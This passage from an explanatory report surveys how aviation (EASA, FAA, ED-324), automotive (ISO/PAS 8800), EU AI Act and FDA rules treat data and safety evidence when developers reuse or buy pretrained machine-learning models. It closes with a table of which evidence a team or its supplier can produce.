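EASA also published a proposed Issue 03 of the *Concept Paper* on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. According to the announcement (EASA, 2026), the draft widens the scope to include reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. It also adds advanced automation that may operate without a person present. The announcement does not mention reuse, so it does not show whether the objectives or the table of changes stayed the same.

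The rules for bought models may be changing. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, reports that the draft would cautiously allow off-the-shelf models such as large language models, subject to careful performance evaluation and strict limits on how critical the function is. The reuse section of Issue 02 has no separate limit of this kind. A team planning to buy a model for a more critical function should therefore check the draft's exact wording before signing a contract.

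mefby also describes a provision for "shadow operations", in which a system runs without controlling anything so that its developers can collect data. This would suit the company in the airport example, because it could record the function's output on real approaches to B before any pilot relied on it. It would still need to keep some of those approaches for testing.

The conference paper suggests that an authority ask applicants how they selected, labelled and protected their datasets, and which evidence the authority can review directly. Other evidence may need an independent assessment. For example, a supplier that refuses to show its training data to customers might show it to an assessor bound by confidentiality.

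EASA also says that an AI tool organisations use in their work may not need qualification (formal evidence that it can be trusted for its purpose) if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output without such checks, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. On that principle, a program that selects reused images might not need qualification if engineers check every selected image. A program that labels test images without human review probably would, because its mistakes would make the test results wrong.

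### The industry standard and the American approach

The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and gave June 2026 as the target for publication. By June 2026, the target had moved to the end of the year, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026). The working group's programme, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, schedules supporting information for June 2027.

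The first issue will cover only supervised models that do not change in service, and only up to development level C. The function at airport B would only just qualify. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will also not accept learned components at levels A and B at first.

The standard is restricted to supervised learning, so it may not cover all of a pretrained model's training. DINOv3, for example, learned from unlabelled images, but a team would normally fine-tune it with labelled ones. SAE International and EUROCAE's summary of the scope does not address this combination, so the team would need to establish whether the standard covers only the fine-tuning or the whole model.

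The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts with individual projects rather than general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The company gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain (ODD), explained how it collected the data and trained the network, and provided its test results. The company and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence would satisfy the existing regulations.

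The function was at level D and only advised the pilot, so the case sets a limited precedent. Collins could also describe the whole training process because the network was its own. A company using somebody else's pretrained model might be unable to describe the data as fully, and would then have to agree with the FAA on what to provide instead.

### Road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a voluntary specification. It builds on the older standards ISO 26262, which covers faults in vehicle electronics, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as a detector missing a pedestrian in low sun. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI system and its data from vehicle-level hazards.

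The specification defines a separate life cycle for datasets, from requirements and design to verification, safety analysis and maintenance. It considers properties that include completeness, representativeness, independence and traceability. A pool of several datasets therefore needs the same justification as a newly collected one. Traceability is likely to be the hardest property to show if one source discarded its original recordings.

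ISO 26262 already allows a supplier to develop a part for an assumed use, and the vehicle's developer then checks that the assumptions hold. If, for example, a supplier trains a pedestrian detector for cameras 1.5 metres above the road and a truck manufacturer wants to mount the camera at 2.5 metres, the assumption does not hold. The manufacturer then needs new evidence or a different camera position.

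The customer and supplier also agree in writing which of them will produce each piece of safety evidence. This works when a manufacturer orders a detector from a supplier. If engineers download a public model, they may have its documentation, but nobody has agreed to answer their questions.

ISO 22440, a draft standard on functional safety and AI systems, may also eventually help with AI tools. According to ELISA, the draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying them.

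### The EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets requirements for the data used to develop high-risk systems, but it does not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate.

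Aircraft and cars come under the EU AI Act mainly through the rules for their own industries. EASA's proposed rules, for example, respond to the section of the Act that contains Article 10, so an aviation developer will have to follow EASA's version of the requirements once it is final.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors in view of the system's intended purpose. The data must also reflect the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system. This is close to checking data against an ODD, although the Act does not require developers to write one.

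The article explicitly allows a combination of datasets to meet the requirements even if no single dataset does. For example, if one hospital's patients are mostly under 50 and another's are mostly over 50, together they might represent a system's intended patients. But developers must also look for biases that could affect health and safety. With pooled data like that in the invented pneumonia example, they should check whether the model uses the hospital as a shortcut.

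Developers also have to record where the data came from, how they prepared them and what they assume the data represent, and they have to identify gaps. A team that records its reuse decisions would already have much of this information for its pooled data.

How the Act applies to pretraining is less clear. It defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters. On a literal reading, this includes the pretraining images, because they were used to set the original weights. Any high-risk system built on DINOv3 would then have 1.7 billion pretraining images within the scope of Article 10, and its developer could not check them. Article 10 gives no guidance on this problem. Developers must still describe in their technical documentation how they used or modified any pretrained systems from other companies.

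The Act also requires a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system to agree in writing to provide the information and technical access that the system's developer needs to comply. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models. Providers of general-purpose models must separately document their models for customers and publish a summary of the training content, although some open-source providers are exempt from the documentation duty.

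These duties will not always produce the evidence a team needs. A summary might list the main sources of the training images without giving the images' altitudes or lighting. A free runway detector may also fall outside both sets of duties, because it does only one task and its developers may have no contract with its users.

### AI in medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses pretrained models more directly in its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which recommends that a manufacturer using such a model specify the dataset it was trained on and explain how the manufacturer obtained the model. The recommendation is not binding, and the FDA accepts other approaches that satisfy the law.

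Naming the pretraining dataset can help a reviewer judge whether the test images might have been in it, though it does not show that the dataset's records resemble a device's intended patients. For example, if a manufacturer tested its X-ray model on the public NIH images and the pretraining set included them, the reviewer would know to ask for a different test. If the supplier refuses to name the dataset, the manufacturer has to find another way to show that its test is independent.

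The draft recommends describing how the developers collected and labelled the data, whether pooled or from a single source, and how well the data represent the intended patients. It also recommends keeping the test data independent and reporting performance for relevant subgroups. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia model did worse within each hospital system than on the pooled data, a difference that pooled results alone would have hidden.

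The FDA can also authorise some future changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes, how it will make and test them, and their likely effect on safety. A manufacturer that wants to retrain a device for each new hospital could specify how many local patients' data it needs, how it will set some of that data aside for testing, and the minimum sensitivity the retrained model must reach. Under the plan, the manufacturer could not install a model that missed that minimum.

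Local evidence is still needed under such a plan, but the plan specifies in advance what that evidence must show. EASA's table instead shows which objectives the company has to meet again when it moves its landing function to airport B.

### What a team can obtain from a supplier

The table sets out who can produce the evidence that these rules ask for when a team uses somebody else's model.

| Evidence | Who can produce it |
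|---|---|
| Performance, stability and robustness inside the ODD | The team, with its own test data |
| Origin and preparation of the fine-tuning data | The team, if it kept the original files and records |
| Model architecture | The supplier, or the team if it has the model files |
| Intended operating conditions | The supplier |
| Pretraining data and reproducibility of the training | The supplier, unless both the data and the training code are public |
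| Independence of the test images | The team, if it recorded them after the model's release |

The team can therefore collect most of the evidence about how the model performs, although this may be expensive. It often cannot get evidence about how the model was trained. The supplier may regard its training data as a trade secret, or may have started from another company's model and know little about the data itself.

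A team has the most influence over the supplier before it buys the model. It can ask for the history of every training stage, notice of any new version, and permission for an authority or independent assessor to inspect confidential records. It should also ask the supplier to keep the exact version it tests available, because an online model could change after approval if the supplier updates it without notice.

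A supplier can provide useful evidence without releasing its training images. It might agree to search them for copies of the team's test images, or to count how many were taken in each altitude range. The team would have to rely on the supplier's results unless an independent assessor could repeat the work. For a public model with no supplier to ask, the team has only what the developers published and what it can measure itself, so it should find out whether the authority will accept that evidence before spending months on fine-tuning.
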